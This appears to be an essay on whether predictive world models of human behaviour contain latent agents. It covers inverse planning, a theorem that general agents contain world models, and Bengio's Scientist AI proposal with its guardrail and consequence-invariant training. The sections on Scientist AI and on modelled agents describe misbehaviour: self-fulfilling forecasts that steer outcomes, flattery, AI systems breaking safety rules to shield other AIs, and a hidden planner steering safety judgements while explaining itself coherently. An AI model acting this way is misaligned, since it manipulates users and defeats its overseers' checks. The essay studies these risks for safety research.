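People's goals and beliefs help to cause the records they leave. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) notes that people write documents to achieve particular aims, while a language model is trained only on the text. He argues that the model can still infer properties of the agent likely to have written a passage, and use them to predict what comes next. But habits, temptation and things people fail to notice also affect the records, so a model that treated every writer or walker as a rational planner would repeat the observers' mistakes.

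The claim about reuse also has good support, since people in the maze and food-truck experiments applied an inferred goal to a new route and found carts they could not see. Yet past behaviour may fit several combinations of goal and belief that lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a woman drives to work over a bridge every day, although a tunnel would be quicker. She may dislike tunnels, or she may think this one is closed. When the bridge shuts and a sign says the tunnel is open, she might take the ferry if she dislikes tunnels, but would drive through if she had thought it was closed. Even a model with a variable for her belief could not determine its value from her daily commute. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent guided by a world model will behave in a new environment, which limit what anyone could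 predict from its past behaviour alone.

The claim about training is the weakest. The success of inverse planning with human observers shows that it is useful to people, who see little of any one stranger, have limited memory and constantly meet new situations. A network trained on billions of journeys may need it less. If 18 of the 20 people go to the station every morning, the rule "head for the station" covers 900 of the 1,000 routes without a variable for any individual. Such rules may be enough when new questions resemble old ones.

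It is also uncertain how strongly training favours compact representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the hypothesis that a network trained to predict text forms an internal world model because this helps it compress what it has learned. It contrasts this with the view that language models learn complex correlations but no causal model of the world. Ordinary training scores a network on its predictions, so any pressure to form compact representations is indirect, for example from the network's limited size.

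Limited computing time can also be a reason to leave a planner out of a world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, points out that quantum theory applies to every molecule, but nobody can calculate the behaviour of a large one exactly, so chemists use rougher theories that need less computation. A learning system with limited computing power should also use rough theories where exact ones need too much computation. The same could apply to modelling people. Working out a full plan for someone who cannot see the whole street takes a lot of computation, and a model might do nearly as well with a rule such as "people look round a corner if what they want may be there", which still refers to what people want but involves no planner.

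A network might make exactly the same predictions as a planner without having a part that corresponds to one person's goal. For example, it could encode a woman's destination, her route and the map in the same numbers, so that any change to its representation of her destination would also change its representation of the streets around her. Researchers would then have a good predictor of agents but could not separate a latent agent from the rest of the network.

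The argument therefore gives a reason to expect latent agents when the records are varied, people's goals are fairly stable, and the model must handle unfamiliar situations. It does not show that every good predictor of human behaviour must have them.

### Which parts of an agent the evidence supports

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "mental world model" for an AI agent's representation of other minds, and lists beliefs, goals and intentions among its contents. The experiments with observers support a slightly different list:

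| Component | Evidence from observers | When a predictor of behaviour would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Adults and infants expect an agent to keep its goal when its surroundings change | People pursue the same end in different places |
| Costs | The food-truck model fitted worse without a cost for each step | Effort affects what people choose |
| Perceptual access | Adults infer hidden carts from where the student looked and turned back | People see different parts of a scene |
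| Beliefs | The food-truck model fitted worse without false beliefs | People are mistaken or unsure |
| Imperfect planning | Planners with limited search matched judgements of agents that got stuck | People's errors have lasting effects or recur |

These components helped in several kinds of task, so they are the best candidates for a general model of people. The form of imperfect planning is the least certain of them, because softmax noise, short search, habit and temptation predict different errors.

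The evidence for additions such as intimacy, concern for reputation and falling objects is narrower, because it comes from the domain for which researchers added each one. A world model might need all of them, and one trained on broad human data would probably also need social variables that nobody has yet tested.

### Why general agents are a different matter

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that is easy to mistake for a proof that world models contain agents. They define an agent as a rule that chooses an action, given a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They show that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P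 that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle sequences of 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. With 5,001 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.01. An agent with δ = 0.5 that can also handle 5,001 subgoals still gives an estimate within about 0.014.

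The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. For example, a robot could choose between making a sticky door open on more than k of 100 pushes and making it open on k or fewer. If it is competent, it pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything useful about the environment from the choices of an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action, even if the agent is perfect.

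The paper compares its theorem, which works out an agent's world model from its behaviour and goal, with inverse planning, which works out the goal from behaviour and a world model. The theorem starts with a competent agent and shows that the agent's choices contain information about its surroundings. To show that a world model of human data contains agents, we would have to start with an accurate predictor and find goals and beliefs inside it. Accuracy alone would not be enough, because an accurate model of the tides is a world model with no agents in it.

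If an agent's environment includes people, a competent agent's choices would have to reflect how those people are likely to act. But the theorem does not establish whether this knowledge is organised around goals and beliefs or is a long list of what people do in each state. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which is rarely true when that state includes what other people believe.

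### Modelling an agent and being one

Suppose that a world model does contain latent agents, and that one of them represents a fraudster who writes to pensioners while posing as their bank. This could mean four different things:

- The model stores facts about him, such as that he wants money and knows when pensions arrive.
- The model computes what he would plan. Asked when he will next write, it works out that he will choose Friday, because pensions arrive on Thursday.
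- This computation steers answers to other questions. A pensioner asks whether a letter is genuine, and the model answers yes because that answer would serve the fraudster's plan.
- The system has goals of its own. Across many users and questions, it gives whichever answers will move money into a certain account, and it changes its methods when one fails.

A system can store facts about the fraudster and compute his plans without steering events or having goals of its own. A chess program works out its opponent's best reply before each move, but it uses a separate rule to choose its own moves and beat the opponent. Similarly, a forecast that the fraudster will write on Friday depends on his plan but doesn't have to help him. Whether the system steers or has goals depends on whether it selects its answers because the evidence supports them or because of what they will bring about.

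Imitation is one of several things that could connect the modelled plan to the system's behaviour. If someone asks a language model to continue the fraudster's letter, an accurate continuation will also be fraudulent. Andreas argues that a model's representation of a writer can influence the text it generates, much as a person's intentions influence their language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* regards this as a danger, because a prompt may evoke a kind of person with goals that nobody mentioned, and the model then generates text that serves those goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. Training that rewards results could also contribute to such behaviour.

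Software around the model can make a similar connection. A user could repeatedly ask the model what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer and report the result back to the model. The whole arrangement would then pursue the goal, even though the model would only make predictions.

Training can also reward answers for their effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which can lead to flattery and other unintended goals. A model that already predicts how people react can use those predictions to learn which answers will please them.

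### Scientist AI

The 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, is meant to keep the understanding and remove these connections. It combines a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which gives the probability of an answer Y to a question X. The system weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is, with each extra bit of description halving the theory's prior probability. Its answer is the weighted average over all the theories, so it doesn't rely on one explanation when several are plausible.

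Bengio and colleagues define agency by three properties: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to be highly intelligent but to have no such preferences, and it can act only by giving probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI system by blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

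The proposal also separates what people say from what is true. The fraudster's letter would enter the data as "someone wrote that the account is blocked", and whether the account is blocked would be a separate, unobserved variable. A system trained this way should be able to estimate how likely the claim is to be true instead of repeating it.

*AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio had not explicitly defined the scope of this world model, and that it might include people's social and mental lives. The later *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) clarifies this by counting people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things that the system cannot observe but should assign probabilities to. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to model planning and deception in others, so latent agents are an intended part of its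 explanations.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, announced the paper in July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The paper calls the central component the Predictor and adds an Explainer, which suggests unobserved causes for the Predictor to assess. It relies on a version of the economy argument. A single fact, such as a property of a compound, can explain what many people write in many contexts, so training should favour variables that represent facts over a separate explanation for each statement. Bengio and colleagues present this as an unproven premise to test.

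The paper also requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards the Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Its example shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A number goes up or down by one at each turn, and the Predictor publishes the probability that it will go up. Any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes correct once it is published. A Predictor could therefore publish 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 otherwise. Every forecast would be correct, but the forecasts would drive the number towards 10 and keep it near there.

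A consequence-invariant Predictor would have to treat mirror-image futures alike. If it published 0.75 at −3, it would have to publish 0.25 at 3 and 0.5 at 0, so it could not pull the number towards 10 from both sides. It could still pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they apply the requirement to the training process rather than to each partly trained Predictor, whose mistakes will rarely be symmetrical. If several forecasts would each make themselves true, separate code chooses between them by criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest estimated risk of harm.

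Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with a guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group untrained, randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, the harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of all 10,000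 occurring together is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But nobody can yet calculate R or C for a real system, and the paper reports no experiments. It covers only the Predictor and notes that a larger system built around the Predictor may still be an agent. Bengio told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he could have explained this part of the plan better, and that a non-agentic predictor could improve the guardrails on existing agents in the short term.

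### Could a modelled agent influence the system?

People who think modelled agents are harmless can argue that the better an ideal predictor models the fraudster, the more probability it assigns to his letter being a fraud. A pensioner who asks about the letter therefore gets a better warning, and the fraudster would benefit only if the predictor modelled him wrongly. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their guardrail. The ideal Predictor may contain models of malicious agents "without being one", and an accurate model of such an agent raises the estimated risk of harm. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues state the general principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about what happens.

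A more difficult case is a theory in which the data come from an agent with a hidden agenda, a possibility that Paul Christiano raised in 2016. Such an agent would predict everything correctly until people relied on it, then give a false answer when it mattered. This theory fits past data as well as the honest one does, so those data cannot count against it. But if the hidden agenda takes 10 extra bits to describe, the theory starts with only 1/1,024 of the honest theory's probability, and past data do not change that ratio. Since the system averages over theories, an honest 5% estimate of harm could fall only to 4.995%, unless the question itself contained evidence for the hidden agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that limited computing power should further penalise a theory that requires calculations not needed to explain the data. The worry remains serious only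 if some theory with a hidden agent is shorter than the honest one, or nearly as short.

These replies apply to an ideal Bayesian predictor. The worry that modelled agents could influence the system is stronger for real networks, and the street example supports it. Training may favour a single planner that works for all 20 people, and such a planner will find the means to whatever goal it receives. If later training rewards the network for results, giving this planner a new goal may be easier than learning to plan from scratch. A fault could also connect the planner to the wrong outputs, in which case the 10,000 mistakes in the chatbot example would have a single cause. If that fault had a probability of one in a million, so would all the mistakes together, and 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would greatly understate the danger.

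Bengio and colleagues reply that their theorem applies whatever causes the mistakes. They also expect the Explainer to reveal much of the Predictor's reasoning, because the Explainer must state its proposed causes in ordinary language. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with agency are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors. But he and his colleagues concede that a network may encode knowledge it cannot express in words, and they remain concerned about a hidden planner that steers safety judgements while giving coherent explanations.

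The rarity of dangerous Predictors among all possible predictors is only weak reassurance, because good predictors of people are also extremely rare and training selects for them. If the predictors that training finds usually contain a reusable planner, dangerous ones could be much more common among them than in a random sample. The theorem allows for this through C, but the argument that C is small assumes that dangerous Predictors have no features that training favours. A planner that helps to predict people might be such a feature. Scientist AI could still work, since a planner that receives only other people's goals would be harmless. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further and predicts that the system will suffer the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents, but nobody has yet built a full version to test either view.

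The case that a model's knowledge about people is harmless is weaker for today's AI assistants. Developers first train them to continue human text and then reward them for answers that people like, and both stages already connect what the assistants know about people to what they do.
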